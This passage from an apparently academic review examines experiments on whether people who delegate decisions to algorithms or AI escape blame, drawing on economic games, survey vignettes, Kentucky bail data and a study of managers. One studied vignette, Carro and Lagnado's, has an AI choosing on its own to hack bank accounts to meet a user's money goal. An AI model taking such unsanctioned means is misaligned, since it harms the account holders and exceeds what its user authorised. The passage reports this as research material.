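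4. Participants could raise or lower the pay of the person who had made this decision for them by up to 40 units, or €4. They named an amount for each combination of own or delegated work and right or wrong answer.

The puzzles used images because people tend to doubt that a computer would fail at arithmetic. The table gives the average rewards in units of ten cents.

| Answer that counted | Delegate could be a person | Delegate could be an algorithm |
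|---|---|---|
| Wrong, own work | 7.29 | 8.53 |
| Wrong, delegate's work | 8.26 | 12.96 |
| Right, own work | 20.28 | 23.78 |
| Right, delegate's work | 20.94 | 27.00 |

All the averages are positive, so even people whose decision had cost someone money usually got a reward, though a smaller one. After a wrong answer, delegating to a person made little difference to the reward (p = 0.559), but delegating to the algorithm raised it by 4.43 units (p = 0.041, meaning that a gap this large would appear about 4 times in 100 if there were no real difference). After right answers, neither kind of delegation changed the reward significantly. Delegating to the algorithm is therefore attractive to someone who wants to avoid blame, because it reduces the blame for failure without significantly reducing the credit for success.

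But the evidence that a machine protects better than a person is weaker than it looks. Feier and colleagues tested each column of the table separately, and a significant result in only one column does not prove that the columns differ. After a wrong answer, delegating raised the reward by 3.46 units more with the algorithm than with a person. A rough calculation from the published averages and p-values suggests that chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in five. Delegating to the algorithm was also followed by a reward 3.22 units higher after right answers, not much less than the 4.43 after wrong ones. So participants may have somewhat approved of using the algorithm whatever the result, without excusing its failures in particular.

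Of the participants who could delegate to the algorithm, 56.2% did so, compared with 46.1% of those who could delegate to a person, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Participants' views of their own performance mattered most, with each additional mistake they believed they had made raising the odds of delegating by about half. Feier and colleagues conclude that people delegated to get a better result for the third person and did not foresee that they would be punished more leniently for using the algorithm.

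Participants seem to have received leniency they did not expect, but nobody asked them what reward they expected. Some may have foreseen the leniency and not cared, since it was worth only about 19 cents on average (4.43 units at a 42% chance of a wrong answer). The sample was also small, so the true difference in delegation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 26 percentage points.

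Solving a puzzle with a correct answer also doesn't require a value judgment. A participant who relied on the wrong set of answers was at worst careless, whereas the principals in the Zurich game took money from others for themselves. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a hospital whose software misreads a scan than to one that has to decide which staff to vaccinate first.

### Shared guilt and dislike of machines

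Decision-makers may also want to escape their own sense of guilt. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, studied this with 399 participants in Jena, Germany. In one version, a single person chose between €10 for everyone and a selfish option that gave the chooser €12 and the recipient €2. In another, two people decided, and the selfish option took effect only if both chose it. In the third, a computer replaced the second person and chose selfishly as often as people in that role had.

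Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to feel more responsible and more guilty when they shared a decision with a computer than when they shared it with a person, since a computer can't bear moral responsibility. On a scale of 0 to 100, people who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than those who decided alone. Those who shared it with a computer did not feel significantly more responsible than those who shared it with a person (p = 0.48), and their guilt was almost the same (p = 0.87). Sharing with a person did not significantly reduce guilt, however, so the finding about guilt is less informative than it might seem. The type of partner also didn't significantly change how often people chose selfishly.

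The computer therefore seems to have reduced people's sense of responsibility about as much as a human partner did. But these participants still had to choose, and a single one of them could guarantee the fair result. Someone who hands the whole decision to a machine might feel quite differently. The Jena experiment also didn't let anyone punish the participants.

An earlier experiment by two of the three researchers behind the puzzles gives reason to doubt that machines offer much protection from blame. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) studied whether people would delegate tasks that affect someone else to a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel, citing an earlier version of the study, report that 26.52% of participants delegated to a computer and 73.48% to a person, although the computer copied how people had behaved. Impartial observers also rewarded participants more for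 delegating to a person than to a computer, whatever the outcome. Gogoll and Uhl measured how useful people thought the machine was and how much they trusted it, but could not establish what caused the aversion.

The two experiments differed in ways that might explain their conflicting results. Gogoll and Uhl had impartial observers judge the delegators, while Feier and colleagues used the people who gained or lost by the decision. The tasks and main comparisons also differed, with the puzzle experiment comparing the algorithm with a participant's own work. People might dislike it when someone chooses a machine over a person, yet forgive a machine's mistake more readily than the delegator's own. This is only a guess without an experiment that varies these features one at a time.

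### ChatGPT as the delegate

People may see a language model as more of an agent than a puzzle-solving algorithm is, because it can explain itself and hold a conversation. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with a recipient and let them involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the session much longer, but around 35% of participants did so, and they gave away significantly less money. In a control version, an ordinary program followed the same steps, which let the researchers isolate the effect of attributing responsibility to an AI.

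The more prosocial participants, who presumably find it harder to act selfishly, were more likely to use the AI option than the more selfish ones. Participants who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to use it, which suggests that they used it to feel less responsible. But people who have given little may also say afterwards that the AI was responsible because it makes them feel better, and the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. The lower gifts are consistent with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, which describes more cheating when a machine acts on people's behalf.

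In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged an unfair division even less socially appropriate when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a person made it. The paper concludes that people cannot simply push the blame onto machines. The ratings don't fully support that conclusion, because someone can find a division inappropriate without holding the user responsible for it.

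People's judgments of responsibility do not always match how much they punish. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish decision-makers about equally whether the advice came from an AI or a person, but judged their responsibility differently. These decision-makers took advice but still made the decision themselves, so a principal who delegates the decision might be punished more or less than they were.

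Using a language model can also hurt the principal before anyone assigns blame. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a large online experiment with several two-player games. Players became less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. This reaction adds to the loss L in the inequality for delegation, and it could easily outweigh a small reduction in blame.

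None of these studies repeats the puzzle experiment with a language model, so they do not settle whether the leniency that Feier and colleagues found was real. They do suggest that any leniency would depend on what the model does, since people may well judge the person who delegated differently when the model carries out a transfer, gives advice or makes an offer.

### Small stakes and young participants

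The unfair division in Zurich was worth 12 francs to the principal, and the leniency in the puzzle experiment was worth 44 cents. An official who decides about vaccines may lose a job or a reputation. Higher stakes would give principals more reason to seek protection, but also give the people harmed more reason to find out who was responsible. Receivers in a game can't demand an explanation or go to court. So even if the effect runs in the same direction outside the laboratory, the percentages from these games are a poor guide to how much blame an official could shift.

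Students may also react to an algorithm differently from patients or pensioners. This matters less for human delegates, because the Normaltown experiment found a small effect among English adults too. There is much less evidence for machine delegates. One experiment with 149 students found a modest advantage, an earlier one found that observers preferred delegation to people, and the surveys of a wider public mostly use imagined cases. An algorithm could plausibly take some blame off a principal, but these games do not establish that it does so better than a person does.

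The puzzle experiment's finding that people did not exploit the algorithm may be the least likely to hold outside the laboratory. Its participants delegated once and had no chance to learn how others would react. When Bartling and Fischbacher had people play their game ten times, the share of principals who delegated to a person rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Receivers kept punishing mainly the delegate throughout. An insurer or ministry that uses an algorithm for years gets far more practice than ten rounds provide.

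Some firms market delegation as a way to avoid blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the McShane Group, a consultancy for troubled companies, which advertised temporary executives who make the unpopular decisions and then leave. The permanent leader can then take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings toward his or her predecessor".

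## Survey experiments: whether citizens and jurors excuse the delegator

Survey experiments lack the real-money stakes of the laboratory games, but they reach a wider public and can cover harms that researchers could not stage, such as a fatal crash. Participants read a short story about a failure, with or without an algorithm in it, and say how angry they are or how much they blame each party. They give up nothing by answering, so these studies measure opinions about blame, not what people would do about it.

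### Anger at the algorithm and at the company

The best-known early result suggested that deployers could expect some leniency. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, reported eight studies of discrimination against women in hiring. In the central one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its screener gave them lower ratings. Some participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and the rest that it was a self-learning algorithm. On a scale of 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. In a replication with about 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, the gap was 0.26 standard deviations. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, and this statistically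 accounted for the difference in outrage.

Those questions were about the screener's actions, but a company has more reason to worry about anger at itself. In another of the studies, 458 people rated their outrage at the company's hiring practices before and after hearing of discrimination. Before, the average was 24 if the company used an algorithm and 11 if it used a specialist. Afterwards, the averages were 65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance. Anger rose less with the algorithm but started higher, so the company ended up no better off.

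A third study did find a benefit for the company. Participants compared two companies that both hired unusually few women, one using an algorithm and the other a specialist, and rated how far each deserved blame, punishment and anger. The company with the algorithm scored about 9% lower (54 against 60). But when both companies hired unusually many women, it also got about 18% less praise (42 against 51). In the inequality for delegation, these figures correspond to s = 0.09 and c = 0.18. With the earlier illustrative values, the company avoids 0.09 × 0.3 × 100 = 2.7 in blame but loses 0.18 × 0.7 × 30 = 3.8 in credit, so delegating leaves it worse off even if the algorithm does exactly what the company wants. The side-by-side comparison may have exaggerated both differences.

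In their last study, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm rather than a person. If real jurors behaved the same way, this would help a company more than slightly milder opinions of it would.

Later work has made the leniency look less dependable. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 participants in which people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who discriminated in the same way. Bigman co-wrote both papers, so rivalry between laboratories can't explain the contradiction. If people do not reliably think algorithms are less prejudiced than humans, the main explanation for the reduced outrage is doubtful.

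The most direct test for public bodies is a Dutch study, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025). In a preregistered experiment (one with hypotheses fixed in advance), the researchers compared how 2,483 participants responded to discrimination by an algorithm and by humans. They found that citizens did not hold the public organisation to a lower standard of responsibility when an algorithm was involved. A sample of that size would very probably have revealed a drop as large as the 0.42 standard deviations in the American study of outrage, but perhaps not a very small one.

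Citizens assigned more responsibility to the organisation when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside party had. So using an algorithm may do little to protect a public body from blame, but buying it from outside may help somewhat. This fits the larger replication of the Normaltown experiment, in which contracting out reduced blame for politicians. The finding also gives an agency a reason to buy software it could have built, even if its staff would then understand the system less well and have more trouble explaining its decisions.

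### What delegation costs a government when nothing has gone wrong

All of these stories include a failure, but in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied how people react to the delegation itself. Each of their 1,198 participants in the United Kingdom read three texts, on tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some texts described officials doing the work as they do now. Others described an AI system doing it and the advantages of the change. A third set described the advantages and added a paragraph on one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on the system, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

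When the text mentioned only benefits, trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but people felt slightly less in control, by 0.36 points on a scale of 1 to 7. Mentioning any one of the three risks lowered trust below its level under human officials and raised the sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants then wanted the state to use less AI.

None of the texts described the matching risks of human officials, who can also be hard to understand and challenge, so participants may have been reacting partly to bad news about government in general. Wuttke and colleagues didn't ask about blame, but one of their questions about control was whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect one's life. People who feel this way might stop looking for someone to blame, which would benefit the deployer, or they might blame the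 government for everything the system does. The experiment can't show which reaction occurs, but it does suggest that ministers who delegate to an AI can lose public trust before any decision goes wrong.

### A judge who follows or rejects a risk score

Many officials receive a score or recommendation from an algorithm but make the decision themselves. The legal scholar Harry Surden argued in 2021 that such an official is safer from blame when following the algorithm. If a judge releases someone with a high risk score and that person commits a crime, the record contains a precise warning that the judge ignored. A judge who followed the score can cite it in their defense.

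*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments that tested both parts of this argument. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others, the judge had advice from a computer algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and either followed a recommendation of probation or rejected a recommendation of prison. Participants rated how much the judge was to blame, from 1 to 10, and rated the advisers separately.

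The first experiment combined two representative samples of Americans, with 923 and 1,842 people. Compared with a judge who decided alone, participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more by 9% of the scale, and one who rejected it more by 6%. Across all the versions with advice, the increase in blame ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 standard deviations, and it had no effect on whether people would vote for the judge. Whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both made no significant difference. Participants blamed an algorithm that had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

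The second experiment, with 1,423 people, kept only the version with the judge alone and the two with an algorithm. The differences pointed in the same direction but were no longer statistically significant. The safest reading is that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame, and that rejecting its advice drew no more blame than following it. In the inequality, s is about zero for a principal who takes advice and keeps the final decision.

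Ozer and colleagues suggest that a judge who follows an algorithm can seem to be abdicating responsibility. Participants who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment also blamed the judge more. One participant wrote of judges that "they hold the office". The researchers estimate that this attitude accounted for about 66% of the effect that following the algorithm had on blame. That figure is hard to interpret because the effect itself was not significant in that experiment, and they warn that the estimate is not very robust.

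Surden's argument may still hold for part of the public. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, participants with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. Few participants trusted experts enough to blame the judge more for rejecting the advice than for deciding alone. A judge might face more blame for rejecting it in a district where people respect experts.

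### Sharing the work with an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people can assign a worker a larger share of the responsibility when the worker's partner is an AI rather than a human. In four experiments with about 1,800 people, participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. In some experiments, the participant was the employee in the story. An internal investigation then found that the team had, for example, discriminated against applicants or lent people more than they could repay. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider with the employee at one end and the partner at the other.

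The employee received 7 to 14 points more out of 100 when the partner was an AI (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations), whether participants judged themselves or someone else. It made no significant difference whether the team had falsified customers' finances or merely mixed up file numbers. A similar pattern appeared in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, where slightly less responsibility moved from the decision-maker to an AI adviser than to a human one.

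Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as having little autonomy because it is bound by its instructions and role, and therefore hold the human responsible for whatever judgment the team exercised. Ratings of autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured them. But participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, and on the same kind of slider, so some may have chosen ratings that fit the division they had already made. The experiments were not preregistered, although the same result in all four makes a chance finding unlikely.

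A more important limit for the question of delegation is that participants could not use the slider to hold the bank responsible for its decision to pair an employee with an AI. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar situation, in which the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures. If customers divide responsibility as these participants did, a bank might protect itself quite well by putting a loan officer next to its model, though the experiments show only that the officer would take some of the blame.

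### Giving an AI a goal and leaving it the means

Blame also depends on how much the person specified. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* by Carro and Lagnado (2026), about 160 British and American participants read about a user whose AI system hacked into bank accounts. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking the accounts. In another, the user only told it to make money, and the AI chose the method. In the third, the AI also chose the goal. Each participant rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

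| Who chose what | Blame of the user | Blame of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the means | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

The user who left the means to the AI received more than 40% less blame than the user who asked for a crime. But the first user also asked for something innocent, so vagueness alone may not explain the difference, which would otherwise suggest a strong incentive to give vague instructions. A fairer test of that incentive would need a user who wants the crime, or at least expects it, and carefully avoids mentioning it.

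Participants also blamed the user less when the story included other possible culprits. Carro and Lagnado ran a version in which the AI's developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants judged the developer severely and the AI about as before, but they were milder towards the user who had given only the goal, even though this user had now also left the system unsupervised. When the story instead described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for the same user dropped from 50 to 28, although the user's conduct had not changed. These comparisons use separately recruited groups, so the exact sizes of the differences should be treated with some caution. Most AI systems have several suppliers and components, however, and a deployer who describes them all in detail may receive less blame.

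People still blamed humans more than machines for doing the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to hack the accounts, participants rated the AI's blame for giving the order at 57, compared with 87 for a human who gave it. They also rated the blame of the person who carried out the AI's order at 87.

### When jurors can no longer blame the AI

An AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay damages, so a court has to assign blame for it to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, examined who receives that blame in a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each juror judged two of four incidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. The jurors first divided 100%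 of the fault among the victim, the company that provided the system, the person who used it and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants blamed it in 40% of verdicts on the manuscript and 37% of those on the deleted data, the two accidents to which the company had contributed, compared with 16% and 10% in the other two accidents. Participants may have given the AI some of the fault they would otherwise have given the company, but other differences between the accidents could also explain the gap.

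In one story, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, and the manuscript leaked. Three participants happened to divide the fault identically in the first round. The table shows what each did when the AI was no longer included.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
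| Second round, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the company, much as the law makes employers answer for their employees. Juror B scaled up the other three shares to total 100%, keeping their proportions the same. Juror C more than doubled the victim's share and lowered the company's. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court simply deducted the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under juror A's verdict and $75,000 under juror C's.

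Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when fault moves from the AI to the victim or the user. How common it is depends on the standard. If the company should take the AI's whole share, as with juror A, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), and some of it reached the victim in 40. If juror B's scaling counts as neutral, fault leaked in 26 of 95 (27%) and reached the victim in 13. The first standard assumes that the company is responsible for everything its system does, which the parties to a lawsuit often dispute. Even by the second, more cautious standard, about one in seven of these verdicts assigned the victim extra fault.

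No group in the experiment divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the change between rounds may reflect second thoughts unrelated to the AI. Real jurors also deliberate together, and they never see a form that lists the AI. They may privately blame the AI and assign its share of the fault to someone else from the start, or they may not consider blaming it at all. About three quarters of the first-round verdicts gave the AI no fault. Some participants insisted that the company should pay. One wrote that if a machine cannot answer for what it does, "its creator should bear the burden".

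### Why the findings conflict

These studies found that using an algorithm reduces outrage, leaves a judge's blame unchanged and increases a loan officer's. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because participants were judging different parties. Bigman and colleagues found their largest effect when people rated the algorithm's own actions, and a smaller or uncertain one when they rated the company. Ozer's participants blamed both the algorithm and the judge. People can blame a machine without blaming its users any less, so knowing that they blame the AI tells us little about whether they excuse the deployer.

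How researchers record answers can make blame seem to shift when it hasn't. Ozer and colleagues, and Carro and Lagnado, asked people to rate each party separately, while Nyilasy and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues asked people to divide a fixed total. Suppose, with fictional numbers, that people always rate a loan officer's blame at 60, a colleague's at 60 and an AI's at 40. If they divided 100 points in proportion to those ratings, the officer would get 50 points after delegating to the colleague and 60 after delegating to the AI, even though the officer's separate rating is 60 in both cases.

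| The officer works | Rating of the officer | Rating of the partner | Officer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| alone | 60 | – | 100% |
| with a colleague | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| with an AI | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The officer's own rating never changes, but the officer's share of the blame does. The AI seems to raise that share by 10 points compared with a colleague, which is about what Nyilasy and colleagues found. It also seems to cut the share by 40 points compared with working alone. Both comparisons are correct, but neither means that anyone thinks better or worse of the officer. Shares are the right measure for a court that has to divide damages. Separate ratings are better for an official who fears losing an election or a job, because voters can be just as angry at two people as at one.

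The person's role also differs between the studies. The judge and the loan officer worked beside the algorithm, had the case in front of them and could have stopped the mistake. The user who told an AI to make money and the participants who delegated their puzzles in the German laboratory game had handed over the choice of method, and they were treated more leniently. It seems reasonable that people expect more from someone who was present and able to object. But the Dutch result does not quite fit this explanation, because citizens held public organisations fully responsible for what an algorithm had done. None of these experiments tests why directly, but perhaps citizens think a public body has a duty to treat people equally that it cannot delegate, whereas a private user has no such duty.

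None of these differences explains why Bigman and his co-authors found that people saw algorithms as less prejudiced than humans in one set of studies and more prejudiced in another. Both sets concern the motives people see behind the same discriminatory act. Public opinion about AI may not be settled enough to produce consistent results.

The stories also make responsibility easier to see than it usually is. A participant learns in a few sentences that a judge chose probation or that a user gave an order. Someone who loses a benefit because of a formula may not know the formula exists, let alone who chose its weights. Bigman and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of such knowledge, in a study of 783 participants who rated their outrage on a seven-point scale. Outrage was 5.85 when a person discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm of unknown origin did. When participants read that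 the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, outrage rose to 5.83, almost the same as for the person. When the company was founded and run by women and had equal pay, outrage fell to 4.96.

The people behind an algorithm can matter more to the public than the algorithm does, if the public hears about them. A deployer's best protection may then be that few people learn who made the choices. Most of these experiments remove that protection by telling participants who did what. A null result for a judge whose decision everyone can see is therefore weak evidence about an agency whose managers approved an algorithm's weights years earlier and kept no record of the discussion.

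## Kentucky bail judges: whether decision-makers use algorithms for protection

There is much more evidence on whether algorithms protect officials from blame than on whether officials use them because they expect that protection. The most informative study on the second question concerns Kentucky, where a 2011 law set out how judges should use risk scores they already had.

Kentucky judges decide whether people who have been arrested must post money to leave jail before trial. They have to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime, and they also have to make a value judgment about how much risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. A judge's mistake may make the news if a released defendant hurts someone, but nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

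### A score and a recommendation

Court officers scored each defendant with twelve yes-or-no questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. A pending case added 7 points, and past misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a verified local address added 2 each. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the top of the moderate range. A past felony conviction added 1 point and made the same defendant high-risk. The officer then described the case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within minutes.

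In June 2011 the legislature, which wanted fewer people in jail, added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A judge could override it by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

The choice of who should get this recommendation was also a value judgment, since the same scores could have been used with a different cut-off. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that matching the judges' existing practice would have required a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14.

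### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compares two explanations of how the recommendation might work. If it only informs judges about risk, it should not change their decisions, because they could already hear the risk level. But judges should release more people if the recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging to them.

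A fictional example illustrates the second explanation. Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a harm of 10. The expected harm of setting bail is then 5. Release has a 15% chance of ending in misconduct, for which the judge expects blame that counts as a harm of 40. The expected harm of release is therefore 6, so the judge sets bail. If the law then recommends release, and the judge expects this to reduce the blame by a quarter, the expected harm of release falls to 4.5. The judge now releases the defendant, even though the chance of misconduct is still 15%.

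Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of roughly half from a base of 31%.

This comparison covers very different defendants, so Albright also looked at those on either side of the cut-off. After the law, defendants with a score of 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those with a score of 14. They also had a milder risk label and fewer felony convictions, but both differences existed before the law, when the gap in release rates was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation, about 40% of the 16% release rate at a score of 14.

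The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before, and this could account for part of the change. To estimate how often judges had already used the risk level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 points, a rise of 30% to 40%. A 2024 version of the paper gave 50% for these marginal cases, and some accounts still repeat that figure.

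The true uncertainty is wider than this range, which is calculated as if the 80% were exact, although that estimate depends on less than three months of data from before the law. Still, the evidence is convincing that a recommendation changed many decisions even though the score behind it stayed the same.

### Information, saved effort or obedience

The easiest rival explanation to test is that the algorithm gave judges new information. Albright picked out misdemeanour cases in which the defendant had no risk points, about 7% of the total. A judge could hardly learn anything new from the label "low risk" about someone with an empty record, yet release without money bail rose in these cases by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

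It is harder to rule out that judges followed the algorithm to save effort. Overriding it took only a few words, but agreeing took none, and a busy judge may also have been glad not to have to think. Yet after the law, judges still demanded money from more than half of the low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, so they can't have been agreeing automatically. The American Constitution Society (2018) found "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed such tools, and little or no effect on incarceration. Some of the people released without bail in Kentucky would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges resisted a risk tool partly because of problems with how the information reached them.

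The most serious rival explanation is obedience: a judge may release more people because the elected legislature asked for it, without thinking about blame. Kentucky's court records can't be used to separate this motive from self-protection, because the same law gave judges both an instruction and an excuse. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that the law forced them to release people, but a judge who was simply obeying might say the same. The results for defendants with no risk points fit obedience at least as well, since a judge should expect little blame for releasing them. But the judges who used to demand money from such defendants were presumably worried about releasing them, and that worry may have included blame.

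The effect also seems to have faded. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites an evaluation by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges' use of the scores rose sharply and then fell just as sharply, as support from the court bureaucracy waned. Weaker pressure from court administrators explains this decline better than a desire for protection does. Judges who followed the recommendation mainly for protection would have had little reason to stop, because it still gave them the same excuse.

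Even if Albright is right about protection, it came from the legislature as much as from the algorithm. Judges already had the score, and their decisions changed when lawmakers set a recommendation based on it. Albright told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature for setting that recommendation. This could explain why Ozer and colleagues found that people did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm, since the judge in their story had no legal instruction to follow it. Kentucky's judges may also have expected protection the public would not have given them.

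### When judges expect more blame

If judges use an algorithm to protect themselves from blame, they should follow it more closely when they have more to fear. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found a similar pattern among judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the judges do not seem to have been making better decisions.

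Fear of blame is a likely reason for this pattern, but that doesn't mean the judges wanted the algorithm to protect them. A judge who wants to look tough before an election will detain more people with or without a recommendation. A judge who trusts the algorithm to protect them from blame should also follow it more often when it recommends release.

Judges do not seem to trust the algorithm enough to rely on it for protection. Albright cites *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Esthappan adds that these harsher decisions departed from the risk scores. Better knowledge of the defendants is unlikely to explain most overrides, since 90% of the judges in that study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Frightened judges may see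 detention as better protection than a low score.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges from four large criminal courts in urban American counties. One, whom he calls Judge Hall, admitted of the risk assessment that "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" for a decision that a victim opposes. Judges in one county described a rule, named after the local newspaper, of avoiding any decision that might appear in it the next day. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges often began by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they disagreed with a score, they mentioned it with the word "despite" and then gave their own view of the case.

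Judge Hall's admission is rare first-hand evidence of motive, and it is more believable because it is unflattering. But he described using the score to defend a decision he might have made anyway. Other judges valued the scores for different reasons. One said he went straight to the number when he had no time to read a file. The same judge may well use the score to save time in one case and as an excuse in another.

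### Managers and a bad forecast

*Managerial advice-taking*, by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, reports an experiment that made protection available to some managers and withheld it from others. The 143 participants came from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and all had a budget and supervised at least one employee. Each played the head of a walking-aid manufacturer and had to forecast next year's sales. An adviser, described as either a human marketing expert or an AI, recommended a figure, which the manager could change.

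Aschauer and colleagues deliberately produced a bad recommendation by using a method unsuited to sales that follow a trend, and the managers could see how it had performed in the past. Better forecasts earned managers at most 67 cents more. Managers whose forecasts were off by more than 10% learned that the board would question their competence and expect a written justification of at least 200 characters.

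Some managers would not have to justify anything if they left the recommendation unchanged, however wrong it was, so they had to choose between a more accurate forecast and protection from blame. The other managers had no such protection, so they had every reason to aim for accuracy.

| Adviser | Protection for following the advice | Average change to the forecast | Average final error |
|---|---|---|---|
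| Human expert | No | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human expert | Yes | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers changed the human expert's bad forecast much less when following it protected them (p = 0.008 in the main regression). Their forecasts also seem to have been worse, although the evidence is weaker (p = 0.090 in a one-sided test). Both groups received the same advice, so its accuracy cannot explain why managers changed it less when it protected them. The rules of the game offered the same protection for following the AI, but managers did not follow it more closely as a result. The difference between the human and AI advisers narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059).

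Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expected their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than a machine. This is plausible in a real company, but the game's instructions already specified how the board would react. Managers also reported feeling less responsible when the AI's advice came with protection (p = 0.010), yet they still corrected the advice. Perhaps they brought habits from work into the game.

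When protection was available, managers who said they would be comfortable interacting with such a system changed the AI's forecast by 4.48%, compared with 6.85% among the less comfortable. Only 33 managers were in this part of the experiment, so the difference is at most suggestive. The experiment also described its AI only in writing, and managers who talk to a chatbot every day may feel differently about blaming one.

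Some managers may have just wanted to avoid writing 200 characters. Aschauer and colleagues reply that this should have made them follow the AI too. That is a fair point, but it relies on the uncertain difference between the advisers. The average change is also a poor measure, because a manager who changed the forecast even slightly lost the protection. The share who left it unchanged would be more informative. Of the 225 managers who took part, 82 failed questions about the instructions. The group with a protective human expert ended up with 23 people and the group without protection with 43, so the groups may have differed in more than the rules they faced.

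### Officials who have to choose the tool

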